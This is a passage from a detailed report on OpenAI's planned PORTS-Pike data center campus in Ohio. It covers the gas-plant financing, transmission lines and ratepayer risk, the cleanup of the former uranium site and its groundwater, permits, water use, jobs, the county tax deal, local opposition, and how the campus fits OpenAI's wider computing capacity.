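3. Japan has at least 45 business days to decide whether to provide the money, mostly through loans that its public financial institutions make or back.
4. The two governments split the project's cash flow equally until Japan has recovered its principal and agreed interest. After that, the United States receives 90 percent and Japan 10 percent.

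Japan can decline a project, but the United States may then raise tariffs and take a larger share of the profits, which gives Japan a strong reason to agree. Japan is putting more than $100 billion behind three American energy projects, including this one, according to E&E News' *Details emerge about US-Japan deal’s massive gas, nuclear AI projects*.

The equal split could make the electricity expensive. If Japan lent $33.3 billion at 5 percent and recovered it over 20 years, it would need about $2.7 billion a year. Because Japan receives only half of the cash flow, the plants would have to earn about $5.3 billion a year after fuel and running costs. If 9.2 gigawatts of plants ran at 85 percent of capacity, that would add about $78 to the price of each megawatt-hour. The $5.3 billion is more than a quarter of the estimated annual rent for the whole campus. The real interest rate and repayment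 period are not public, and the governments could agree to a slower repayment.

Federal officials were still promoting the investment in mid-October, when Assistant Energy Secretary Tim Walsh visited Cincinnati (Steffen, 2026, *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*). But in November SB Energy still had no agreement on the plants' funding or ownership, so the Japanese money is only planned.

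### The cost per kilowatt

The Ohio budget of $33.3 billion for 9.2 gigawatts works out to about $3,620 per kilowatt. That is about 45 to 80 percent more than the roughly $2,000 to $2,500 per kilowatt that US developers estimated large new gas plants would cost in 2025.

Turbines have become scarcer since then, so the difference from 2026 prices is probably smaller. The budget may also include items that developers often leave out of a plant's quoted cost, such as a gas pipeline, interest during construction or a reserve for overruns. The governments have not published a breakdown.

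It is also unclear whether the $33.3 billion is meant to cover the larger plan. If it is, the cost falls to about $3,265 per kilowatt. If the cost per kilowatt stays the same, the extra gigawatt would require another $3.6 billion in funding.

### How the power reaches OpenAI

The plants will connect to the public grid, and AEP Ohio is to carry the electricity to the campus. The landlord's affiliate is to buy the power under purchase agreements, and OpenAI is to pay for it on top of the rent, with partial backing from Nvidia.

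The affiliate would presumably buy electricity from the government-controlled company that would own the plants. That company can't have signed a final agreement yet if the plants' ownership isn't settled. The price, the length of the contract and who bears changes in the price of gas are therefore unknown. These terms matter to OpenAI because a 20-year lease on a data center is worth little without affordable power.

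The affiliate could also buy electricity from other generators through the PJM market, as it would probably have to for the first 800 megawatts. It would then depend on market prices, and the promise to match the campus's demand with new generation would lapse.

### The new lines

AEP Ohio's $4.2 billion plan includes four substations and several 765-kilovolt lines, which operate at the highest voltage used on the US grid. AEP Ohio says one such line can move six times as much energy as a 345-kilovolt line.

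Of the publicly known parts of the plan, the 51-mile Baku-Gavin transmission line is the furthest along. It would run from a new substation near Piketon, the village closest to the campus, through Pike, Jackson and Gallia counties. AEP Ohio's transmission company cannot start building it until the Ohio Power Siting Board approves the route. The board scheduled a public hearing for 27 October. Salley reports that three environmental groups opposed to the project, including the Ohio Environmental Council, planned information sessions for residents before the hearing.

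| Regulator or grid operator | Its role | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio Power Siting Board | Approves the routes of the lines and the sites of large power plants | Hearing on the Baku-Gavin line scheduled for 27 October 2026 |
| PUCO | Regulates what AEP Ohio charges its customers; asked PJM to study the project | Request sent on 15 June 2026 |
| PJM | Studies whether the grid can handle the campus and its plants | Study agreement signed by mid-October 2026 |
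| FERC | Rules on the study agreement and on transmission charges | Agreement filed on 13 October 2026 |

The siting board's standard review takes 150 days, according to a PUCO presentation. Some projects on existing industrial sites qualify for a 90-day review. FERC normally acts on a filing like PJM's within 60 days, so a decision would probably come around 12 December. But that decision would cover only the agreement to study the project. PJM must still complete the study, and the parties would need further agreements before construction.

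### A way around the queue

PJM is to study the project under its "state agreement approach", which lets a state request transmission for its own policy goals if it takes responsibility for the cost. New Jersey used it to plan connections for offshore wind farms. In June, a PUCO official asked PJM to use the approach for the Ohio lines, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Ohio Uses NJ Wind Tool to Fast-Track Piketon Gas/AI Power Lines* (2026).

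The agreement also lets the gas plants bypass PJM's regular queue for new power plants. In February, a PJM spokesperson had told POWER Magazine that the project would be treated like any other and could apply in April. The studies alone would then have taken one to two years. About 220 gigawatts of proposed plants entered that application round, according to *In PJM, power developers are ready to build* (Thomas, 2026), an opinion article by the head of a group of power producers.

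Those producers could object that the exception is unfair. PJM made a similar argument in June, when it opposed a waiver for a $2 billion gas plant whose developer wanted changes because of turbine backlogs. PJM argued that the waiver would be unfair to other developers, according to Howland's *PJM opposes waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in fast-track interconnection review* (2026). The Ohio plants have a better case because the state requested the study and the project includes its own demand, but FERC still has to accept that case.

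New Jersey's experience shows the risk of planning transmission lines for a single purpose. Its offshore wind program stalled, and in April 2026 PJM's *Mutual Agreement to Terminate the Amended and Restated State Agreement Approach Agreement* began the formal process of ending the agreement under which the lines were planned.

### Will ratepayers pay?

OpenAI promises that SB Energy will pay the full cost of the new lines and grid upgrades, and that ratepayers in Ohio and the wider region will pay none of it. AEP Ohio was more cautious in March, when it wrote that SB Energy's payments would "help avoid increases" in transmission rates.

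Without such a commitment, ratepayers would probably pay part of the bill. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, regulators approved 37 transmission projects for data centers in Ohio in 2024, at a cost of about $1.3 billion, and utilities recover such costs from all their customers. The lines for this campus would cost more than three times as much as those 37 projects combined.

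Ohio already has a rule that protects ratepayers from some of this risk. In July 2025, PUCO (2025) ordered AEP Ohio to create a special set of charges, or tariff, for data centers. For up to 12 years, large new data centers must pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity they sign up for, even if they use less. They must also show they can afford it and pay an exit fee if they cancel. The Energy Department announced that SB Energy and AEP would agree to a dedicated rate structure for the campus, which may go further than the tariff. The companies have not published its terms.

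If SB Energy signed up for 9,570 megawatts but finished only half of the campus, the 85 percent rule would still require it to pay for about 8,130 megawatts. Ratepayers would be well protected as long as SB Energy could pay, but it would collect only half the rent it had planned on. If SB Energy went bankrupt, AEP Ohio would have to rely on any deposits or guarantees it had obtained.

The 12-year limit on minimum payments is another weakness. Minimum payments that started in 2029 would end by 2041, but OpenAI's last leases are to run until 2052, and the lines could last decades longer. If OpenAI left in the 2040s and nobody replaced it, AEP Ohio might try to recover any unpaid cost from other customers.

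The size of that risk depends on when SB Energy pays. If it pays for each line as AEP Ohio builds it, the utility will have little left to recover. AEP Ohio said it would present a "cost-recovery approach" to regulators, which suggests that it may spend some of the money first and collect it over time. At worst, if SB Energy paid nothing and AEP Ohio's 1.5 million customers covered the whole $4.2 billion, each would owe $2,800 before interest. PUCO and FERC would be unlikely to allow that, and SB Energy will presumably have paid part of the cost before any default.

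The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's official advocate for residential customers, supported the 2025 tariff settlement but still questions AEP's plans for large data centers. In July 2026 it asked AEP to justify transmission for a 1,000-megawatt customer in Kentucky, including whether that customer had signed a binding service agreement (Ohio Consumers' Counsel, 2026). The same question matters more in Ohio, where the demand is about ten times as large. AEP describes the campus as contracted, but without seeing the contract, nobody outside the companies can tell what SB Energy would owe if it canceled.

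Ratepayers could also face costs that the promise about lines does not cover. The first 800 megawatts will compete for scarce capacity, which could raise prices across the region. Later, the gas plants will compete with homes and other power plants for fuel. SB Energy can reduce the first problem by paying for new capacity, as PUCO wants data centers to do, but it has little control over the regional price of gas.

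### What could delay the power

After the first stage, the campus must add nearly 8.8 gigawatts of demand between 2029 and 2032, or about 2.2 gigawatts a year. To keep pace, the developer would have to bring about 19 turbines into service each year.

An SB Energy executive told a reporter on 27 August that the turbines for the plant's first phase had already been bought, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Massive OH Project Has Its Turbines; Changes the Utica Gas Math* (2026). That removes one common cause of delay, at least for that phase. The executive's statement doesn't establish when the manufacturer will deliver the turbines or whether SB Energy has secured the rest of the 77.

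Buying more turbines could be difficult. AEP's chief executive, Bill Fehrman, called them "a scarce resource" in August, after AEP secured 13 gigawatts of turbines for its own plants (Howland, *AEP secures 13 GW of gas turbines*, 2026). AEP's subsidiary Appalachian Power plans to spend $17 billion on new gas plants (Proctor, *Appalachian Power Investing Nearly $25 Billion For Gas and Coal Power Plants*, 2026). GE Vernova and its main competitors are expanding production (Patel, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, September 2026), but new factory capacity takes time to build.

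The lines have a target date of 2029, which leaves AEP Ohio about three years to get permits, acquire land and build them. A delay to the Baku-Gavin line would be especially disruptive if most of the gas plants are at its far end, because finished plants could then stand idle while finished data centers had no power. The existing lines might carry more than 800 megawatts in the meantime, but neither OpenAI nor AEP Ohio has promised that.

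The gas pipeline may take longer than the turbines or the lines. At full output, 10.2 gigawatts of efficient gas plants would burn roughly 1.5 billion cubic feet of gas a day, and less efficient turbines would burn more. The Energy Department mentioned a new interstate pipeline in March but did not name its builder, route or completion date. The pipeline would need FERC's approval and land along its whole route, and getting both often takes several years. The plants also need air permits.

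The most urgent problem is the lack of an agreement on who will fund and own the plants. SoftBank or SB Energy can pay for deposits and early work, as one of them evidently did for the first turbines, but they are unlikely to spend $33 billion on plants that they expect the US government to own. If the governments do not settle the funding in 2027, power for the second stage will probably arrive after 2029.

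## The former uranium site, its permits and the local bargain

The federal government built the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant between 1952 and 1956 to enrich uranium, at first for nuclear weapons and naval reactors and later for commercial power plants. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The plant raised that share by turning the uranium into a gas and pumping it repeatedly through porous barriers, which took a great deal of electricity and cooling water. It stopped enriching uranium in 2001.

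The plant employed thousands of people over several decades, and its closure hurt the surrounding region (Sabin, *What the PORTSfuture holds*, 2023). Local and federal officials have been trying to bring new employers to the 3,777-acre site. In January 2026 the Department of Energy awarded Centrus Energy $900 million to expand its uranium enrichment there (Ohio University, *PORTSfuture groundwork continues to pay off with job growth*, 2026). The department had also listed Portsmouth in 2025 as one of 16 federal sites that could host data centers (CBS News, *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*).

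### The cleanup and who pays for it

The old plant left behind contaminated buildings, soil and groundwater. A federal contractor has been cleaning up since 2011, and the current contract is worth up to $5.87 billion over 10 years, according to GovConWire. It covers demolition, soil and groundwater treatment, and disposal of uranium material. Crews are now demolishing X-333, a 33-acre former enrichment building, according to the Department of Energy. The department expected the job to take about five years when they started.

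SB Energy is to pay for some of the cleanup. The Department of Energy wrote in its fact sheet of 20 March that the company had committed to "paying for accelerated cleanup", but four days later, in an article about the groundbreaking, it wrote that the company would be "helping fund" it. The second description is probably more accurate, since the government already pays for most of the cleanup. The department gave no amount either time, so it is unclear how much sooner the work will finish.

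### Mostly private land

Most of the campus will be next to the federal site, though early reports placed it on federal land. An SB Energy subsidiary leased 189 acres from the department in February 2026, according to Baxtel. That is 5 percent of the federal site. SB Energy expects to put a substantial majority of the 17 buildings on private property, according to its prospectus, which the local reporter Jason Salley cites in *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (2026). WSRW's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026) describes a map the county handed out in November. The map shows one of the smaller buildings inside the road that circles the old plant and one other data center complex elsewhere on federal land. The other 15 or so buildings would stand on private land, much of it farmland north and east of the plant.

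The federal site still helps the project because it already has high-voltage lines and a water system, and federal agencies have promoted the campus as a way to reuse the site. But SB Energy also needs to buy private land from local owners, which involves people who have no connection to the old plant. Some residents have received letters from land buyers.

### The permit applications

SB Energy is applying for permits piecemeal. Salley's review of Ohio Environmental Protection Agency (Ohio EPA) records from September and October found plans for six large data center buildings near Bobo Road, another computing site along Dutch Run Road, a gas plant of up to 1.77 gigawatts and a 33-mile gas pipeline. The gas plant would provide about a sixth of the 10.2 gigawatts planned for the campus, so SB Energy or its partners will need approval for several more plants.

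Running all 10.2 gigawatts at full output would release roughly 30 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, based on the gas consumption estimated above. The 1.77-gigawatt plant would account for about 5 million of that. For people living nearby, nitrogen oxides and fine particles matter more, and the amounts emitted depend on the turbines and their pollution controls. The data centers will probably add backup generators, which run only occasionally but also need air permits.

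The first phase would affect 14 streams and 18 wetlands in the Lower Scioto River watershed, according to Salley's *Ohio EPA to take public comment Nov. 4 on PORTS wetland permits* (2026). Portsmouth DevCo is applying for the state water permits. Anyone who fills a federally protected stream or wetland needs a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers. The state must normally certify first that the work meets its water quality standards, so a delay at Ohio EPA can also delay the federal permit. Filling wetlands that federal law does not cover requires a separate state permit.

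| Approval | Agency | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Lease of 189 federal acres | Department of Energy | Signed in February 2026 |
| Stormwater authorization for construction | Ohio EPA | Approved |
| Water quality certification and isolated wetland permit | Ohio EPA | Public meeting on 4 November; comment period ended 12 November; agency sent comments on 20 November |
| Permit for work in streams and wetlands | Army Corps of Engineers | SB Energy applied on 27 May; federal reviews due to finish by 29 January 2027 |
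| Approval of a gas plant in Pike County | Ohio Power Siting Board | Public hearing scheduled for 10 December |

The project has been on a federal fast track called FAST-41 since June, according to the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026). FAST-41 gives a project a public timetable and a lead agency but does not exempt it from any environmental law. Agencies had completed two of four federal reviews by late November, according to the Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026), a government tracking page. The same page shows that the timetable has been extended once, on 28 September, when the Army Corps obtained more time for its environmental assessment and permit decision.

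The federal review covers much less than the whole campus. The dashboard lists the project as two data center buildings on about 1,300 acres, less than half of the private land in SB Energy's original notice. SB Energy needs the permits for those two buildings first, so starting with them makes sense. But a review of two buildings may not consider the combined effect of 17 buildings, the power plants and the pipeline. The other buildings will probably need their own permits wherever they affect streams or wetlands.

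SB Energy must also protect wildlife, and was consulting the US Fish and Wildlife Service about the endangered northern long-eared bat and other bats that could live on the land. Developers often can't cut down trees while bats are roosting in them, which could limit when crews clear land for later buildings.

The schedule of public meetings has been hard to follow. A local Facebook post listed another Ohio EPA hearing for 12 November, but WSRW reported in *Public Meeting(s) on Part of Massive Data Center Planned for Pike County* (2026) that it could not confirm this, and later added that the agency had probably rescheduled the hearing. The power plant hearing on 10 December at Piketon High School is confirmed.

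### Solvent in the groundwater

Ohio EPA's most serious known concern is long-standing groundwater contamination under the federal site, just west of the planned data centers. The Department of Energy is still treating several plumes of trichloroethylene, a degreasing solvent that can cause cancer. On 20 November Ohio EPA warned the developer that pumping groundwater nearby could pull the plumes off the site, according to Salley (2026), in *‘Any pumping could pull the plumes off-site’*.

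Pumping from a well lowers the water table around it, which draws in groundwater and the solvent dissolved in it. The campus may not need its own wells, because OpenAI expects to use the department's existing water system. But construction crews often pump groundwater to keep deep excavations dry, so the risk could arise long before the data centers open. The warning does not mean solvent has already spread to the developer's land. SB Energy could reduce the risk by keeping excavations shallow or treating any water it pumps.

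Four days after the warning, the Department of Energy wrote to an affiliate of the developer about the air monitors and six groundwater wells that the department uses to track pollution from the old plant. The equipment now stands on land the developer has bought, so the department needs the new owner's permission to keep it there. Without permission, the department would remove the equipment or abandon it in the ground. SB Energy has good reason to agree, since the wells could show whether its construction was moving the solvent.

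### Water for cooling

OpenAI promises that the data centers will use closed-loop, air-cooled systems. Liquid carries heat from the computing equipment to outdoor units, where fans cool it before it returns to the building to be reused. Many other data centers cool their equipment by evaporating water, which they must keep replacing.

OpenAI expects that, after the initial fill, the campus will use about as much water as an office building with a similar number of people, including water for maintenance and landscaping. If 2,500 workers each used 15 gallons a day, the total would be 37,500 gallons a day. OpenAI also notes that the data center will use much less water than the uranium plant did, but that is an easy standard to meet because the old plant needed so much cooling.

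OpenAI plans to publish an estimate of the campus's water use once the site design is final, and to report actual use every year after that. Until it publishes that estimate, residents have no official figure for the initial fill or daily use. The estimate matters most to regulators and the county, who are deciding now.

The promise also covers only the data centers, so a water estimate for the whole project would have to add the gas plants. Many large gas plants use their exhaust heat to make steam, and those that cool the steam by evaporation consume roughly 200 gallons of water per megawatt-hour. At full output, a 1.77-gigawatt plant of that type would consume about 8.5 million gallons a day, more than 200 times the office estimate. The Ohio plants may use air cooling or turbines without a steam stage, which would need far less water.

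Air cooling generally uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, and thousands of outdoor fans can be loud. Noise was one of the complaints residents raised in November.

### Counting the jobs

Estimates of construction jobs range from 10,000 to 35,000.

| Source | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy, March | More than 10,000 over 4 years | More than 2,000 |
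| OpenAI, August | 35,000 over 6 years | 2,500 |
| Federal projections cited in October | Up to 30,000 at peak, on a 5-year timeline | More than 1,000 |
| Pike County and its lawyer, November | 25,000 to 30,000 | About 2,500 |

The October figures come from J News Network's *Leaders talk jobs, investment as PORTS campus takes shape in Pike County* (2026), which attributes them to the Department of Energy. If that attribution is right, the department's estimate of construction jobs roughly tripled in seven months, while its minimum for permanent jobs fell by half.

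The sources probably count different things. A peak figure is the number of people working at the busiest time. A total for the whole project includes everyone who works on it at some point, even for a few months. Some forecasters count "job-years", so one person working for six years counts as six. OpenAI did not define its figure of 35,000, but if it meant job-years spread over six years, an average of only about 5,800 people would be working at a time.

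The scope of the work does not explain the difference between the job estimates. The department's March figure is the lowest, even though it includes the power plants, pipeline and transmission lines as well as the data centers, while OpenAI attributes its 35,000 jobs to the data center. The plans grew between March and October, but only by about a gigawatt of gas generation. The March estimate of "more than 10,000" may have been cautious, since it sets no upper limit.

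A peak of 30,000 workers would be hard for the area to absorb. Pike County has about 27,000 residents, so most of the workers would have to commute or move in temporarily. That would bring business to shops and landlords but could also raise rents and crowd roads.

The permanent jobs are fewer but could matter more to the county in the long run. The campus would have about 150 permanent workers per building. Pike County expects the jobs to pay an average of about $110,000 a year, for a total payroll of $275 million. OpenAI and SB Energy say they will work to prioritize local workers, but nobody has promised how many will be local. The Southern Ohio Diversification Initiative (SODI), which promotes redevelopment at the site, says a recruitment center for employers there and nearby opened in May.

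### Community funds

SB Energy and OpenAI have each committed $40 million to the community. SB Energy's money is part of a community benefits agreement announced in March. OpenAI's is a grant fund for priorities that residents choose, such as schools, health care and housing.

OpenAI also promised up to $84 million in credits for Codex, its programming tool, at $100 each for about 844,000 Ohio students. It adds the credits to the two funds, which provide $80 million in cash for the community, and gives the total as more than $160 million in benefits for Pike County and Ohio. About half of that total is OpenAI's own product, which costs the company less than its list price and goes to students all over the state.

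### The tax deal under negotiation

The county is negotiating for much more. On 18 November its commissioners approved a non-binding term sheet with SB Energy. The agreement it outlines would be worth $3.3 billion to $4.1 billion if the company builds all 17 data centers.

| Payment | Amount | When SB Energy would pay | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place of property taxes | $1.5 billion | $120 million by September 2029, then $5.4 million a year for each operating building | A 15-year exemption from all real property tax on each building |
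| Upfront capital | $300 million | $100 million each when construction financing closes for buildings 1, 3 and 5 | A sales tax exemption for construction materials, through a new port authority |
| Guaranteed local sales tax | $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion | $5.9 million to $8.8 million a year for each operating building, for 15 years | Conditions still under negotiation |
| County's project costs | Up to $6 million | First $2 million within 30 days of signing | Documented costs |

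Most of the money depends on construction. If SB Energy signed the agreement but never financed or opened a building, it would owe the $120 million in early payments and some of the county's costs. If it opened only half the buildings, the annual payments would fall by half.

The property tax exemption could be worth far more than the payments that replace it. The $1.5 billion in payments averages $5.9 million per building per year. At an assumed tax rate of 1.5 percent of market value, that would be the full tax on a building worth about $390 million, but the average building is likely to cost about $9.3 billion. Much of that cost is for electrical and cooling equipment that may not count as taxable real estate, but the payments would match the normal tax only if about 4 percent of the cost were taxable.

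The sales tax guarantee also looks small beside the value of the equipment. One full set of chips and servers for the campus may cost $350 billion, so each percentage point of sales tax on it would raise $3.5 billion. If the state exempts the equipment, the county would collect little of that without a guarantee, and even with one it would give up most of the possible revenue.

These comparisons make the deal look worse for the county than it may be. SB Energy might have chosen another site if it faced the full taxes, and even $92 million a year in property payments would be a lot for a county of this size. The exemptions would also end after 15 years, while the leases run for 20, so the buildings could be subject to normal property tax for at least the last five years of each lease. But OpenAI and SB Energy signed their leases in August, a month after the county began negotiating, which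 makes it harder for SB Energy to threaten to go elsewhere.

In August, OpenAI forecast "hundreds of millions of dollars" in state and local taxes over the project's lifetime. The county's proposed payments are several times that amount. OpenAI may have to make those payments, since Baxtel describes the Ohio leases as triple-net, which means the tenant pays the taxes.

The county government would share the money with other local bodies. Two school districts, two townships and several public services would split the property payments, and most other towns, townships and schools would receive part of the upfront capital. A new body, the Pike 2040 Foundation, would receive at least $60 million of that capital and a fifth of the guaranteed sales tax payments. SB Energy has not agreed to the additional annual payments the county has proposed for the foundation.

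At the meeting where the commissioners voted on the term sheet, one of them said that negotiators had finalized it at 1:30 that morning and that the board had never seen the whole document before, according to Salley's *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (2026). The county's lawyer told the meeting that no money would be paid until the parties signed a final agreement. They had not signed one when the county took public comments on 24 November.

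### Support and opposition

Supporters see a rare chance to replace the jobs the region lost when the uranium plant closed. On SB Energy's page of endorsements, US Senator Bernie Moreno said the campus came "after 40 years of promises", and State Senator Shane Wilkin called it the most significant economic development in southern Ohio's modern history. US Representative Dave Taylor, whose district includes the site, has pointed to the area's land and skilled workers.

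Building trades unions have an interest in the project, which could employ tens of thousands of people for six years. According to OpenAI, the campus has a memorandum of understanding with North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation of construction unions. OpenAI also plans to work with the Ohio building trades council on training and apprenticeships. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement how much of the work the memorandum reserves for union members.

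Supporters can also argue that few places suit such a project better. The site has been industrial for 70 years and has strong grid connections, and SB Energy's money could speed up a cleanup that residents have wanted for decades. That argument is stronger for the 189 federal acres than for the farmland where most of the buildings would go.

About 100 people filled the county's meeting room on 24 November, WSRW reported. *Do our lives not matter?* (Salley, 2026) reports that residents spoke about contaminated land, relatives who had died of cancer, letters from land buyers, water, noise and their homes. John Oberle, a lawyer for the county, told them that "nothing has been decided" and acknowledged that construction would be disruptive. He said the county had heard from or contacted residents through 25 open houses and more than 28,000 postcards.

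Many residents distrust assurances about safety because of what happened at the uranium plant. Vina Colley, who began working there in 1980, told The Post, a student newspaper at Ohio University, that she left with three tumors, heart failure, beryllium disease and other illnesses. She later campaigned for the federal law that compensates sick nuclear workers. The Post also cites a 2022 study by the epidemiologist Joseph Mangano that found a high rate of cancer in Pike County. That rate alone doesn't show that the plant was the cause, because smoking, age and access to health care also affect it. But the government has accepted that work at the plant made some people ill, so residents have reason to ask for evidence before construction disturbs the ground nearby.

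The opponents' best argument is that the county is negotiating tax exemptions of at least 15 years before residents know how much water the project will use, and before Ohio EPA has decided whether the developer can build safely next to the solvent plumes. The commissioners could address much of this objection by waiting for the water estimate and the state's decision before they sign. But waiting would delay the first payments, and SB Energy wants to open its first buildings in 2028.

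## How the campus fits OpenAI's computing plans

At full size, the Ohio campus would use about as much power as all seven earlier US sites in Stargate, OpenAI's data center program. Those seven will need just over 9 gigawatts when finished, according to *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), an April survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers. Only the Abilene, Texas, site was running at the time.

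### The capacity OpenAI has now

OpenAI says it used about 0.2 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats these figures as IT-gigawatts. OpenAI rents this capacity, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave.

Growth at the Abilene site gives a rough minimum for OpenAI's computing capacity in late 2026. The site went from 206 megawatts of computing at the end of 2025 to an estimated 824 megawatts on 1 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Oracle has confirmed 618 of the 824 megawatts, and Epoch AI inferred the rest from how long the earlier buildings took. If OpenAI kept everything else it was using, it now has at least 2.5 IT-gigawatts in total. The Ohio lease covers more than three times that. The campus would be more than six times the size of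 the largest known AI data center now running, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI puts at 1,246 megawatts.

The next table lists OpenAI's main US sites and contracts. Capacities in plain gigawatts may include cooling and other overhead.

| Site or supplier | Partners | Capacity | Type of contract | Start | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and CoreWeave | – | Part of the 1.9 IT-GW in use at the end of 2025 | Cloud | In use | Operating |
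| Abilene, Texas | Oracle, Crusoe | 0.82 IT-GW | Cloud; Oracle owns the chips | September 2025 | Operating |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Oracle, Vantage | 1.4 IT-GW | Cloud; Oracle owns the chips | Complete in late 2028 | Under construction |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oracle, STACK | 2.2 GW | Cloud; Oracle owns the chips | Complete in late 2028 | Under construction |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Oracle, Vantage | 1.3 GW | Cloud; Oracle to own the chips | Complete in late 2028 | Under construction |
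| Saline Township, Michigan | Oracle, Related Digital | 1.4 GW | Cloud; Oracle to own the chips | Complete in late 2028 | Under construction |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | 1.2 GW (0.75 IT-GW) | Building lease | Complete in late 2028 | Under construction |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank, Foxconn | Under 0.3 GW | Unclear | Unknown | Land partly cleared in April |
| Amazon | – | 2 GW | Cloud | Not public | Announced |
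| Cerebras | – | 0.75 GW | Multi-year supply | Not public | Announced |
| TensorWave | AMD (chips) | 0.46 GW | Six-year supply | Not public | Announced |
| PORTS-Pike, Ohio | SB Energy, Nvidia | 8.0 IT-GW | Building lease | 2028 to 2032 | Land partly cleared |

Oracle's contract has no separate row because it covers several of the sites listed. In July 2025, OpenAI and Oracle agreed to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts, a deal worth more than $300 billion over five years, according to OpenAI (2025). The Amazon figure comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, the Cerebras figure from Converge Digest, and the TensorWave figure from Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026).

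The Shackelford County site in Texas had no computing online in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. On 19 November, Texas approved 2,582 megawatts of gas engines to power it, according to Michael Thomas (2026), writing in the newsletter of the research firm Cleanview. An earlier permit had covered less than half of the power the site needs. The Ohio campus still needs approval for its power supply.

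SB Energy's site in Milam County is the closest comparison for Ohio because it has the same developer and tenant. In September 2025 OpenAI expected that Milam County and Lordstown could together reach 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months, by about March 2027. By April 2026 Epoch AI projected that Milam County would not be complete until late 2028. It also saw no large data center construction at Lordstown, where local officials had banned future data centers. SiliconANGLE puts SB Energy's two Texas campuses at 1.59 gigawatts when fully running, about twice the computing capacity under contract there. Overhead may explain some of the difference, or SB Energy may have room to expand.

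### The campus's share of the total

By the end of April 2026 OpenAI had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts of US computing capacity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). The Ohio lease in August raised that to about 18 gigawatts, so the campus makes up roughly 44 percent of the total. The share is approximate because OpenAI may not have counted the first 10 gigawatts in IT-gigawatts.

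Counting only its own hardware, Nvidia puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments through 2030 at about 12 gigawatts, or about 16 if it extends its support in Ohio to the rest of the campus.

| Nvidia's count | Total | Ohio | Ohio's share | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the initial guarantee | 12 GW | 4.25 GW | 35% | 7.75 GW |
| With the guarantee extended | 16 GW | 8 GW | 50% | 8 GW |

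The larger count is hard to reconcile with a construction schedule that runs to 2032. If SB Energy delivers 800 megawatts in 2028 and then builds at an even pace, about 4.4 IT-gigawatts will be ready by the end of 2030. The other 3.6, or 45 percent of the campus, would open in 2031 and 2032. Nvidia may be counting capacity that OpenAI will have ordered by 2030 but that is not yet running. At Nvidia's average of $37.5 billion per gigawatt, those 3.6 gigawatts represent about $135 billion of the $600 billion in sales Nvidia forecasts through 2030.

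Converge Digest's *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* describes OpenAI's plan to reach 30 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. The 10 gigawatts contracted by April, TensorWave's capacity and the part of the Ohio campus due by 2030 add up to about 15 gigawatts, roughly half the target. That total excludes any other contracts signed since April and any outside the United States.

That target may also change. In November, after candidates who favored restricting data centers won elections in several states, OpenAI was discussing whether to revise its 2027 capacity expectations, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

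### What became of Stargate

On 21 January 2025 OpenAI and SoftBank announced Stargate, then planned as a single new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion "immediately". According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the initial shareholders were to be SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. SoftBank would be responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, with Masayoshi Son as chairman.

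While Abilene was still under construction, heise online reported in *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* that the Stargate venture had apparently signed no contracts, and that Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank. By September 2025, OpenAI was calling Stargate its "overarching AI infrastructure platform" and counting projects with CoreWeave toward the total. Bloomberg wrote in April 2026 that the name had become "a catchall brand" for all of OpenAI's data center plans.

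Different companies now finance each site under separate contracts, so the $500 billion is a total of what many companies might spend rather than a single fund. Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal* includes the Ohio campus in Stargate. OpenAI's August announcement does not use the name, but this makes little practical difference because Stargate is mostly a label.

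OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it had passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. It counted capacity as secured once it had signed contracts for it. A week earlier, Oracle had said that Abilene, the flagship site, had 200 megawatts in operation.

Such contracts and plans can fall through. In March OpenAI canceled an expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft took over the neighboring 900-megawatt site. OpenAI also paused a project in the United Kingdom because of high energy costs and dropped one in Norway, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) warned that "financing models and partnership structures may evolve".

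Abilene can also be used to check the Ohio schedule, because it is almost exactly the size of Ohio's first stage. Crews began clearing land in Abilene at the end of May 2024, and the full 824 megawatts took about 29 months. At the same pace, Ohio's first stage would be finished in August 2028, counting from the March 2026 groundbreaking. But crews in Ohio had not laid foundations for the first buildings by early November, and if the real start was in the autumn, the stage would be finished in about March 2029. SB Energy has some slack, since it only has to deliver buildings ready for chips, while the Abilene figure includes installing them.

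SB Energy would have to build much faster in the later stages, delivering about 1.8 IT-gigawatts a year from 2029 to 2032. That is nearly three times what OpenAI's partners added at Abilene in the first ten months of 2026. Cleanview reported in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* that Abilene's first buildings went up faster than any others it had measured.

### Building, renting or owning

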